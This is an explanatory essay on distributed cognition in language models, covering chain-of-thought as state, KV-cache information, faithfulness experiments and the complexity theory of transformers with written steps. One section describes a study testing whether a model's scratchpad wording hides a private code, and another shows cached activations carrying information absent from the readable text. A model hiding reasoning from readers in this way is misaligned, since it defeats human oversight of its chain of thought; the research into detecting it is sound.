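# Distributed cognition in AI systems: how a network and an external workspace reason together

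## What it means to reason with paper, for people and for networks

Distributed cognition is an approach in cognitive science that studies remembering, calculating and reasoning as processes that can run across several people and the objects they use, as well as inside one head. Many AI systems can now be studied the same way. A language model, a neural network that produces text, often solves a problem by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, by keeping files, or by calling other programs. Anything outside the network that it uses in this way is its workspace, and the two together can sometimes finish reasoning that the network could not finish alone. This idea is older than language models, and an early version starts with the example of doing a sum on paper.

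In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues modelled the mind as a parallel distributed processing (PDP) network, in which simple units excite and inhibit one another until the whole network settles into a stable pattern. That pattern counts as the network's interpretation of its input. Settling works well for recognising a word but seems poorly suited to logic or arithmetic, so they considered how people manage to do both. Few people, if any, can look at 343 times 822 and see the answer. But anyone who has learned the school method can write one number above the other and see that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 changes what is on the page, and the person can then see what to write next.

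A set of units can hold only one pattern at a time, and a network that has settled stays as it is until its input changes. A sequence of thoughts therefore needs something to keep changing the input. With a page, the network's own output can do this. The network moves a hand to alter the page, the altered page becomes new input, and the network settles again. Repeated rounds of this ordinary pattern matching make up serial reasoning. Rumelhart and colleagues estimated that settling takes about a few tenths of a second, so whatever a person does in under half a second is essentially parallel, and whatever takes several seconds is a series of settlings. They had begun to think that this loop is the main kind of symbol processing people can do.

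People can also multiply small numbers and follow syllogisms without paper. "Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models" proposes that they do this by learning to imagine the page. Given that all A are B and no C are B, a person can draw a circle for A inside a circle for B, put C in a separate circle, and see that no A are C. With practice, the same person can picture the circles instead of drawing them. To show that a network could supply its own input in this way, the paper describes two small networks for tic-tac-toe, one that chooses a move and one that predicts the opponent's reply. Each network's output was fed to the other, so the pair could simulate a game. The paper suggests that language could work the same way. A network can take its own words as input, and because the words capture only parts of the richer state that produced them, they steer what comes next.

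The tic-tac-toe model shows that such a loop can run. It is not evidence that people learn mental arithmetic by first working on paper, and the authors called these ideas "highly speculative". The philosopher William Bechtel later found some support for the claim about the physical page. He trained networks to construct simple proofs in sentential logic, to test whether pattern recognition could work on external symbols. The networks reproduced the proofs from their training and also built new ones, though these were similar.

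Kirsh (2010) points out in *Thinking with external representations* that a person alone with a problem and a pencil gains no new information by writing, since everything on the page could in principle have been worked out in the head. But writing changes how the person can work. A drawn line stays in place while attention is elsewhere, a ruler can measure it, and a person can build a structure on paper that is too complex to hold in mind. Much the same is true of a language model's written steps. The network and the original question determine everything in them, apart from the element of chance in picking each word.

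### The cockpit as the unit of analysis

Edwin Hutchins, who developed distributed cognition as a research programme in San Diego, made his case with ships and airliners. An airliner slowing down to land must change the shape of its wings in stages by extending flaps and slats, and each stage has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. His paper *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* traces how pilots use these speeds in the cockpit of an MD-80 jet. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a display, finds the card for that weight in a booklet, and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots for a wing with nothing extended and 128 knots for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. Both pilots then slide small pointers, called speed bugs, to these speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. Later, when the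 approach gets busy, the pilot who is flying can see the needle near a bug and call for the next flap setting without recalling the number or even reading it.

Another pointer, an orange one, marks the target speed for the final approach, and its base happens to be about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the base, the pilot can see that the aircraft is within five knots of the target. Looking replaces the subtraction, just as it replaced a calculation with the 6 below the 3 and the 2.

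Hutchins takes the whole cockpit as his unit of analysis: the pilots, cards, dials and the words the pilots exchange. He argues that this system remembers the speeds and that its memory "is not made primarily of pilot memory". He objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, because they change the task into one that needs less memory rather than improving the pilots' memories. Studying the whole cockpit also has a practical benefit, because an observer can see many of its representations directly, unlike those in a pilot's head. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) similarly treats the navigation team of a US Navy ship as one computational system.

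Hutchins had observed more than 100 flights, but his cockpit paper is a stylised account of a procedure, and he grants that the duration and quality of the pilots' own memories are unknown. The paper argues convincingly that the cockpit could remember its speeds with little help from those memories. Measuring how much they actually help would take a different study, perhaps one with the speed bugs removed from the airspeed indicator. Research on language models has the same gap between what a system's structure allows and what its parts actually do.

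*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) defines a cognitive process by what takes part in it, wherever the parts are. A process can spread across a group of people, across internal and external structure, and across time, when the product of an earlier step changes a later one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI, describing how extending a model into an agent moves cognition from the model to the system, where people can inspect it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a network with an indexed file store as a different cognitive system from the network alone, in line with the extended mind thesis, the philosophical claim that a notebook can be part of a mind.

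### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. The weights form a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. In a forward pass, the network runs once from input to output, taking in text and predicting the next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which depend on the input.

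The context is the text that goes into a forward pass, made up of the instructions, the question and everything the model has written so far. After each pass, software picks a token from the prediction, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. A chain of thought (CoT) is the text of any intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the answer. The next pass takes the chain of thought as input whether or not it is faithful.

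In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare this arrangement to a person at a whiteboard who loses all new memories every ten seconds and in each interval can read the board and add one word. Only the text carries over from one forward pass to the next, whereas the schoolchild doing a sum uses paper to supplement a memory that continues between marks.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer computes activations at every position in the text and can draw on earlier positions. Software usually caches the earlier activations, so a later pass can build on work that never appeared in writing. But as Levy and colleagues note, the network could recompute everything in the cache from the text. Inside the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result that first appears near the top can get back to the bottom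 only as a written token. The number of layers therefore limits the serial depth of a pass, which is the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before.

A model can also use workspaces outside its context, such as files, databases and programs it can call. The software around the model, called its harness, controls what enters the context, what the model can store and which tools it can use. Text in the context is input to every pass while it stays there. A file affects the network only after the harness copies some of it into the context, often because the model requested it, but a file can outlast the session and be far longer than the context.

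*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes a scratchpad, which keeps earlier results available for later steps, from a tool such as an interpreter, which computes new values. When a model uses an interpreter, ordinary software does part of the reasoning, and any account of the network's contribution has to exclude that part. *The Library Theorem* counts a store as a genuine extension of the model only if the model consults it, so a model that already has the answer in its weights and ignores the store is reasoning alone.

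### What counts as a representation

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. Four of its methods come up constantly.

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a pattern of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that a person can put a name to each feature.
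- Activation patching means copying activations from one run of the network into another and recording how the output changes.
- An attribution graph is a map, for one particular input, of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, but not whether the network uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses a well-known case in which researchers trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, then read the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of only 1.7%. That result alone does not establish that the network used the board state to choose moves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites models that encode linguistic properties their task did not require. Larger probes make the problem worse because they may score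 well by inferring features that the network does not use, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) warns. Researchers often prefer linear probes for that reason.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning applies the word "representation" to almost anything that lies between input and output, and offers four conditions that together suffice for the real thing. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, if the system can exploit that information, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and if R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour. Carrying information has an exact meaning here. The mutual information

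I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

must be above zero, where H(z) measures how widely probability is spread over the possible values of z, and H(z | R) measures the spread that remains for someone who knows R. That alone is a weak demand. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A walker steers by the streets, so for the walker the map represents the streets and does not represent the ink.

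A representation in a network is information that a researcher can decode from the activations and that later computation in the network uses. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers remove or change it and see whether the later computation changes as expected. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes ablation, the disabling of some part of a network, as the simplest such intervention. Ablation is imprecise because single neurons often help to encode several concepts at once, so disabling one can disturb more than the researcher meant to test. Rumelhart and Hutchins call marks on a page external representations. These marks produce a representation in the network only when a forward pass reads them and uses the information they hold.

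### Three senses in which reasoning can be absent from the network

The claim that a piece of reasoning "is not in the network" can mean three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The reasoning may be *beyond one pass*, meaning that the network can't get from the question to the answer in a single forward pass. Either the problem requires more serial depth than the layers provide, or training never produced weights that can solve it in one pass. A proof about depth applies to every network of a given kind, while a failed test of no-CoT capability (what a model can solve when it must answer at once) applies only to the model tested, and the next model may pass. Neither finding shows what the activations hold during the many passes of a written solution.

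Or the reasoning may be *absent until written*. When a model working out 343 times 822 writes its first 6, the final answer, 281,946, may not be anywhere in its activations yet, because the model may still depend on partial products it hasn't written. Once it has written those products and a later pass has read them, they are in the activations, where a probe could find them. So one researcher who probes the network before the writing and another who probes it afterward can report opposite results and both be right. Researchers have to test for this absence in each model and task, since a network may work out more than it writes, like the person at the whiteboard who does several sums mentally and writes down one number. Even if a model does work out a product step by step, it might be able to produce the same product in one pass.

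Finally, the reasoning may be *never whole*. Each pass represents what it needs for the next mark, and no pass represents the entire procedure or argument. Similarly, in a cockpit, the path from the aircraft's weight to the position of the flap lever runs through a display, a card, a pointer and a spoken word, and the pilots can land without any one of them having the whole path in mind. For a network, the procedure would exist in the weights that produce each step and the text that links the steps, but no activations would represent all of it.

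This is the hardest of the three claims to establish. Probes at every token may fail to find an overall plan because there is none, or because the plan has a form that those probes cannot detect. The claim is easier to refute, since it would be enough to decode one representation of the whole plan and show that it affects later steps. The claim also does not follow from a limit on what a network can do in a single pass. A person can know the entire method of long multiplication and still need paper to carry it out. Similarly, a network might represent a complete plan at the outset but be unable to execute it in one pass.

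## How written text carries a computation from one step to the next

A language model that does long multiplication on a page runs many forward passes, and what it has written connects each pass to the next. Levy and colleagues put this loop into a formula. Let M be the network, treated as a function that takes a text and returns one token. Starting from S₀, the user's input, each pass produces a slightly longer text:

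Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here ⊕ means appending the new token to the text. The loop runs until the model finishes its answer. Since software usually picks tokens partly at random, M is a function only if its input includes the random seed. Apart from that seed, only the text differs from one pass to the next.

In computing, the state of a process is whatever it must keep from one step in order to take the next. Levy and colleagues call their view "State over Tokens" because the text serves as the state between steps. A state only has to hold what the process still needs, unlike a log, which records what the process has done. Quite different computations can arrive at the same state.

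### 343 times 822 in the loop

Suppose a model works out 343 × 822 by splitting 822 into 2, 20 and 800. Each row of the table takes several passes, because a long number usually spans more than one token.

| On the page | What the network must compute | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 343 × 822 | 343 × 2: three digit products, no carrying | 686 |
| the above and 686 | 343 × 20, or 686 with a zero on the end | 6,860 |
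| the above and 6,860 | 343 × 800: three digit products with carries of 2 and 3, then two zeros | 274,400 |
| the above and 274,400 | 686 + 6,860 | 7,546 |
| the above and 7,546 | 7,546 + 274,400 | 281,946 |

By the last row, the network no longer needs 343 or 822. It only has to add two numbers, and it could add them just as well if someone else had written them.

A row of long multiplication can still be hard to compute in a single pass. Models usually write numbers from the left, but carrying runs from the right. To write the 7 in 274,400, the network needs the 3 carried from the middle digit, which depends on the 2 carried from the last digit, and neither carry has been written down. Writing the carries makes each pass easier. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on working that gives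 each digit its own line. In that format, 343 × 800 would begin with 3 × 8 = 24, digit 4, carry 2. The next lines would be 4 × 8 = 32, digit 4, carry 3, and 3 × 8 = 24, digit 7, carry 2. Each line needs one product and at most one small addition, to include the previous carry.

With no working on the page, the network has to do far more before it writes a digit. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out what each digit of a product requires. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call the digits of the two numbers a and b. Then digit c and carry r in column k are

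sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

with no carry into the first column. For the hundreds digit of 343 × 822, the column sum is 3 × 8 + 4 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 38. A carry of 1 from the tens makes 39, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 3. That single 9 draws on six of the nine digit products, three in its own column and three through the carry. The leading 2 can depend on all nine, and a model that writes from the left must produce it first.

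Zhu and colleagues also trained their model to answer with no working. It began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. With the working, its accuracy was close to perfect.

### Two mistakes a reader can make

The forgetful person at Levy and colleagues' whiteboard may leave out some of the working and use abbreviations or private signs, so an observer could easily misread the board. To distinguish the ways this can happen, Levy and colleagues replace the network with a much simpler function that computes Catalan numbers.

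The Catalan numbers are a sequence that turns up in counting problems. The first is C₀ = 1, and each later one comes from those before it:

Cₙ = Σ CᵢCₙ₋₁₋ᵢ, for i from 0 to n − 1

The function reads the numbers so far, computes the next one and adds it to the list, which grows to 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get 42, it computes 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. The list doesn't show any of those multiplications or additions. The earlier numbers are necessary for the calculation, but few people would say they explain it.

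The text may be an incomplete record of the computation. A function could compute two Catalan numbers at each step and write only the later one, leaving 1, 5, 42, then recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them. The function also may not use the text at all. Catalan numbers have a direct formula, (2n)! / (n!(n + 1)!), which gives 42 for n = 5. A function that used this formula and ignored everything on the page would produce the same list.

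The model also may not read the text as people do. Levy and colleagues imagine a function that adds 10 to everything it writes. Its list would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took these numbers at face value would get every one wrong. The function's calculations are unaffected because it subtracts 10 from each number before using it. At the end, it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports the answer, 42.

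These examples show what is possible, but trained models may behave differently. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that training on huge amounts of ordinary language inclines models to use words in something like their ordinary meaning. To find out, researchers have to change the text and observe what happens, because reading it can't settle the question.

### What passes from one step to the next besides words

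Levy and colleagues seem to overlook the cache when they claim that only the text carries over between passes. At each position in the text, every layer of a transformer computes a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later positions draw from that position, and the value is what they draw. As *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) explains, the software stores these keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache.

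In the ordinary loop, written text does carry the computation from one step to the next, because the network could rebuild the whole cache from the text. But the cache can hold results that nobody could find by reading the text.

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers without written working. They first trained it on full working, then removed more of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The network reached 100% accuracy, while an identical network trained only on questions and answers stayed below 1%. A 12-layer network did no better without the gradual training.

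In the successful network, the first layer at each position attended back to one digit from each number and stored information about their product. When the network later had to write a digit of the answer, its second layer attended to the positions that held the relevant products. Later passes therefore used partial products that the network had never written. Bai and colleagues traced this mainly through attention patterns, which record how much each position draws on the others. Probes also decoded the running sum sₖ + rₖ₋₁ much more accurately from this network than from the unsuccessful one. These results from a tiny network built for one task are evidence of what a cache can hold, but large models may use theirs differently.

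When software deletes text but keeps activations that the network computed from it, those activations can carry information that the remaining text does not. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each one. After the model writes a summary, the software removes the block but keeps the summary's cached activations, which the network computed while the block was still visible. To test whether those activations mattered, the researchers recomputed them from the question and the summaries alone. The model still wrote each summary with the full block in view. Accuracy on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

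Some of that drop may instead have occurred because the model had trained only with activations computed while the block was visible, and the recomputed ones differed from those. A separate experiment tested more directly what the activations hold. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block, then trained a probe to read its digits from the cache of the block's summary. The summary's text was unrelated to the passcode, yet the probe got 60–70% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 26.7% in an 8-billion-weight model and 23.0% in a 32-billion-weight one for the next summary, which was written after the block had been removed. For a summary written before the passcode appeared, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

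The passcode was useless for the problem, so the probe doesn't show whether the model would use such information. *AbridgeKV* (2026) provides evidence on this question. Its method compresses each block into the cached activations of pause tokens, special tokens that contain no words. The experimenters planted a sentence giving a made-up quantity a random four-digit value and asked for the value several blocks later. The model could recall it after eight compressions as well as after one, but never without the pause tokens' activations. The model's own solutions also depended on these activations. When a later block reused a number, the model gave its remaining digits a probability of 0.99 with the activations intact and about 0.69 without them. In systems like these, the state is the remaining text plus the cache, and the text alone is no longer enough to continue the computation.

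### Why a written token does what the cache cannot

Even with the cache, each step in a chain of dependent operations must happen in a higher layer than the one before. If the network computes a carry in layer 20 while processing one token, later passes can read it from the cache, but only into layers above 20. The chain can continue across token positions this way, but it can't go past the last layer.

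When a model writes a token, that token enters the network at the first layer, so the next operation can use every layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses this fact to define a measure that counts only the serial depth a system can reach between readable outputs, such as tokens. A new token can extend the computation, but it carries very little information. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind that choice consist of thousands of numbers.

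Zhu and colleagues found signs of this climb when their multiplication model did another task, which was to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers. The path ran from top left to bottom right and could move only right or down. For each cell, the model wrote down the largest total of any path reaching it. Probes could not read the next total from the early layers, and their accuracy rose sharply only around layer 20. Because the result is available so late, few layers remain to use it in the same pass.

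A network can return a vector to its bottom layer instead of a word. For this experiment, Zhu and colleagues had added a small module that let the network write a whole number as a single vector and read it back as input. On multiplication, accuracy was almost the same as with written digits. On grids of four rows by five columns, where the totals are larger, it fell by 9%. They then merged neighbouring cells of a five-by-five grid, so that the network had to do up to three rounds of comparing and adding before it could write a number. This worked when the totals had one or two digits, but accuracy dropped almost to zero on larger numbers. Each written step has to be close enough to the previous one for the network to reach it in a single pass.

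### Changing the numbers on the page

If a model reads back what it has written, then changing a written value should change the answer in a predictable way. Zhu and colleagues tested this on products of two four-digit numbers. They replaced one number in the model's working with a random one of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, and the model wrote 59,471, the result that follows from the altered carry, instead of 59,451.

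Of 9,999 such edits, 7,383 (about 74%) led to the answer that the altered working implied. Nearly half of the other 2,616 were shortcuts, mostly on multiplication by 0 or 1. For example, when the researchers changed a carry in 7967 × 1000 from 0 to 9, the next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the original product. It seems to have copied 7967 rather than assembling the result from the lines above. The written digits had no effect on the result of that subproblem, just as the Catalan list has no effect when the function uses the direct formula. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes in adding or assembling partial results, which don't show that the model ignored the edit.

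The model had trained on the exact procedure it was writing out, so we would expect it to have learned to use each line. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested Qwen3-4B, a later model with 4 billion weights that had no such training. They gave it invented facts of the form "the r of X is Y", where X and Y are made-up names, and asked it to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing the name it reached at each step. Then they replaced one written name with another, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 88.2% of 873 cases, the model followed the facts from the new name to the answer they implied.

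Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried activation patching. They left the original name in the text but replaced its activations at one layer with those from a run in which the model had written the other name. At layer 8 of 36, this produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the written steps matter. That conclusion seems too strong, because patching one layer changes less than editing the text. The original name remains in the text and in the cached activations of the lower layers, where later positions can still read it. Even patching the relevant fact in the question gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time. Editing the text is a more direct test of the narrower question of whether later passes use what is written.

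By layer 20 the patches no longer had any effect, which suggests that later passes take in the written name in the early and middle layers. This result and Zhu and colleagues' probes, though they come from different models and tasks, both fit a loop in which the network reads a value in its lower layers and produces the next one in higher layers. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its written steps. Patching changed its answer as predicted in 68.4% of cases on two-step chains, but only 29.7% on six-step chains.

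Long chains of thought are harder to test in this way because they repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from experiments that removed or altered one step at a time, and suggests that the model can recover the answer from other steps. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use a step, because the same information may also have been available elsewhere in the text.

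### Paraphrased and irrelevant working

Editing values can't rule out a private code in the wording, such as a choice between bullet points and numbered lists that stores a bit of information for later. Researchers looked for such a code in an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had another model paraphrase 10,000 of its scratchpads, all with correct solutions to maths problems. Then they trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very close scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. If the wording had held information that the model needed, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

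Some codes could survive this test. A paraphrase keeps the numbers, so it would not remove the 10 that the Catalan function adds, though a person checking the arithmetic would probably notice it. Some patterns of wording might also have survived the rewriting. The result applies only to one early version of one model on mathematics. Within those limits, it is good evidence against the hidden codes that would be hardest for a reader to spot.

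The researchers also trained copies with an empty scratchpad and copies that counted from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did badly, so on these problems extra tokens alone were a poor substitute for written working.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Beyond Semantics* that seems to point the other way. They trained networks of about 380 million weights from scratch, each on 500,000 examples, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. One network saw only mazes and solutions. Another also saw the working of A\*, a standard search algorithm, which lists each cell that the search visits and its estimated cost. A third saw each maze and its solution with the working for a different maze.

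On new mazes of the same type, the network trained without working solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct working solved 79.9%, and the one trained on mismatched working, taken from the wrong mazes, solved 83.3%. On a less regular, cave-like type of maze that neither of the last two had seen in training, the network trained on correct working solved 0.0% and the one trained on mismatched working solved 11.7%. The gap was larger when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different type of training maze, where the networks solved 56.2% with correct working and 89.1% with mismatched working. The networks trained on mismatched working never wrote a valid search, even when their solutions were right.

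Training a network on correct working did not ensure valid searches either. In a further test, a network trained on correct searches of up to 3,500 tokens solved 16.2% of mazes that required 4,000 to 4,500, and only about half of those solutions followed from a valid search. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions weakened the link between correct solutions and valid searches in the networks trained on the second type of maze. For the network trained on correct working, accuracy on that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

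These results don't directly contradict the editing experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on working in which each value helped predict the next, and the model learned to use those values. In the mismatched mazes, the working held nothing useful about the problem, so the network must have benefited from something other than its content. The extra positions may have given the network room for calculations in its activations, as some experiments with meaningless filler tokens suggest. Training on searches may also have taught it something about mazes in general. Comparing separately trained networks can't distinguish these explanations.

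When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and mismatched working in the training data, accuracy fell with a small share of mismatches but recovered with larger shares. They take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. The result also fits the idea that networks learn how far to rely on written working. On this view, a network can learn to use reliable working or to ignore useless working, but does badly when it can't tell which it has.

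Irrelevant searches helped the maze networks enormously, but counting to 3,000 did little for the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experiments differ in network size, amount of training and type of problem, any of which could explain the conflicting results. The maze results do show that better performance with written steps doesn't prove that a model uses their content. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes to match.

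## What a network of fixed depth gains by writing intermediate steps

Zhu and colleagues' network failed on the grid when it had to do too much between one written number and the next. Every network has such a limit, because each pass goes through the layers only once. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, can describe this limit without training a network. Its theorems cover which problems a single pass could solve for inputs of every length, and how many written steps would be enough for the others.

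A longer input gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel but no extra layers, so total computation grows while serial depth stays essentially fixed. In a 40-layer network, information goes through at most 40 rounds of attention, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand.

### Circuits as a model of one pass

Theorists study this kind of computation with Boolean circuits, in which gates such as AND, OR and NOT combine bits. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. A complexity class is the set of problems that a given type of circuit or machine can solve. In the first three of the four classes used here, circuit size may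 grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | What it allows | A problem it contains |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant depth, with AND and OR gates that read any number of bits at once | adding two numbers |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | counting, sorting, multiplying |
| NC¹ | depth that grows like log n, with gates that read at most two bits | evaluating a logical formula |
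| P | any step-by-step computation whose number of steps grows polynomially | solving a system of linear equations |

Each class contains the one above it. TC⁰ is provably larger than AC⁰, because no AC⁰ circuit family can compute parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s), while a TC⁰ family can do so by counting the 1s. Nobody has proved that NC¹, or even P, is larger than TC⁰.

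The complexity class of a single forward pass depends on the network's precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. If precision grows like the logarithm of the input's length, the network can average over all positions accurately enough to count. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that such a pass lies within TC⁰, and they start from that result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Real networks have constant precision, since they use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers however long the input is. For constant precision, Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a pass lies within AC⁰. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. These limits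 hold for every setting of the weights, so better training can't remove them.

Multiplication is in TC⁰, even though it involves carrying. Li and colleagues also showed that fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC⁰ if their activations are wide enough. So the theory doesn't rule out computing 343 × 822, or a product of much longer numbers, in one pass. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed to learn multiplication for some other reason. A problem that the theory does rule out for one pass has to be harder to do in parallel than multiplication.

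### Five cups

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. Someone reads out a list of specific rearrangements and asks for the final order. A network that can write intermediate steps may apply the rearrangements one at a time.

| Shuffle | Order written |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| swap the first two cups | B A C D E |
| move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| swap the first and last cups | D B A C E |
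| reverse the row | E C A B D |
| move the third cup to the front | A E C B D |

A network can track five cups by writing down their order after each shuffle. Each line depends only on the line above it and the next shuffle. The cups have only 120 possible orders, so one fixed rule covers every step, and a longer list of shuffles only requires more lines.

Without writing intermediate steps, the network has to get from the left-hand column to the last order in one pass. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so the network could combine each neighbouring pair into one, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million, which puts the problem in NC¹. But the number of rounds grows with the number of shuffles, so for a long enough list this method needs more rounds than the network has layers.

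Some versions of the puzzle have a shortcut. If every shuffle only moves cups from the end of the row to the front, the final order depends on the total number of cups moved, and the network can count them. Counting fails for general shuffles because their sequence matters. For example, swapping the first two shuffles in the table gives A E B C D instead of E B A C D. Rows of up to four cups still have constant-depth shortcuts, but these are more elaborate than counting.

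These shortcuts stop working with five cups. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is complete for NC¹, which means that a constant-depth circuit can translate any problem in NC¹ into a list of shuffles of five objects whose final order gives the answer. If a TC⁰ family solved the cups for every length, it could therefore solve everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists think TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but this is unproved. The claim that no fixed-depth network with logarithmic precision can solve the cups for every length depends on this conjecture.

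For networks with constant precision, the claim can be proved without relying on a conjecture. If every instruction is either "swap the first two cups" or "do nothing", the final order shows whether the number of swaps was odd. Determining this is the parity problem, which is provably outside AC⁰.

### What a given number of steps buys

Merrill and Sabharwal write CoT(t(n)) for the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps on inputs of length n. They compare it with TIME(t(n)), the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Their main result, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right, is

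TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where ⊆ means that the class on its right contains the class on its left. In other words, a transformer needs at most one written step for each step of the Turing machine, and a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in roughly the square of the transformer's number of passes.

What this means in practice depends on how fast t(n) grows.

- With a *logarithmic* number of steps, about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, a network gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that it can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, and they found no concrete problem on which so few steps would help.
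- With a *linear* number of steps, in proportion to the length of the input, a network can do anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of its input. The cups are an example, with the 120 orders as states.
- With a *polynomial* number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

A network that writes only about log n intermediate tokens for an input of length n gains little, because a circuit can check every text it could have written. Li and colleagues point out that if each token is 0 or 1, there are only 2ᵀ possible texts of T tokens, or about n when T is about log n. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which each token is what the network would have written next. This adds only constant depth, so a constant-precision network with logarithmically many steps stays within AC⁰. When T grows in proportion to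 n, the number of possible texts is exponential in n, too many for a polynomial-size circuit to check.

The lower half of the theorem, on what transformers can do, depends on several assumptions. Precision must grow with the logarithm of the total length, including the written steps. Each attention head averages equally over the positions with the highest score, and no position attends to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal also allow a slightly more general form of layer normalisation, the operation that rescales activations between layers. The upper half, on what transformers can't do, doesn't need the assumptions about attention and normalisation.

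Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. For any polynomial T, if a family of circuits computes a function using T(n) gates on inputs of length n, a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can compute the same function by writing about T(n) steps. The circuits can be of any depth, and the width of the transformer's activations only has to grow like log n. The theorem allows a different network for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths.

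### How the constructions work

The transformer that Li and colleagues construct writes the outputs of a circuit's gates one at a time. They illustrate this with a circuit that has two input bits and two gates. The first gate, NOT, reads the first input. The second, AND, reads the second input and the output of the NOT gate. On the input 0, 1, the network writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate, which is the answer.

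The circuit's wiring is stored in the positional embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position in a transformer. The embedding at each position specifies the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention retrieves the input bits, the rest of the layer applies the gate, and the network writes the result. Each written bit is fed back in at the first layer, so each pass has to compute only one gate.

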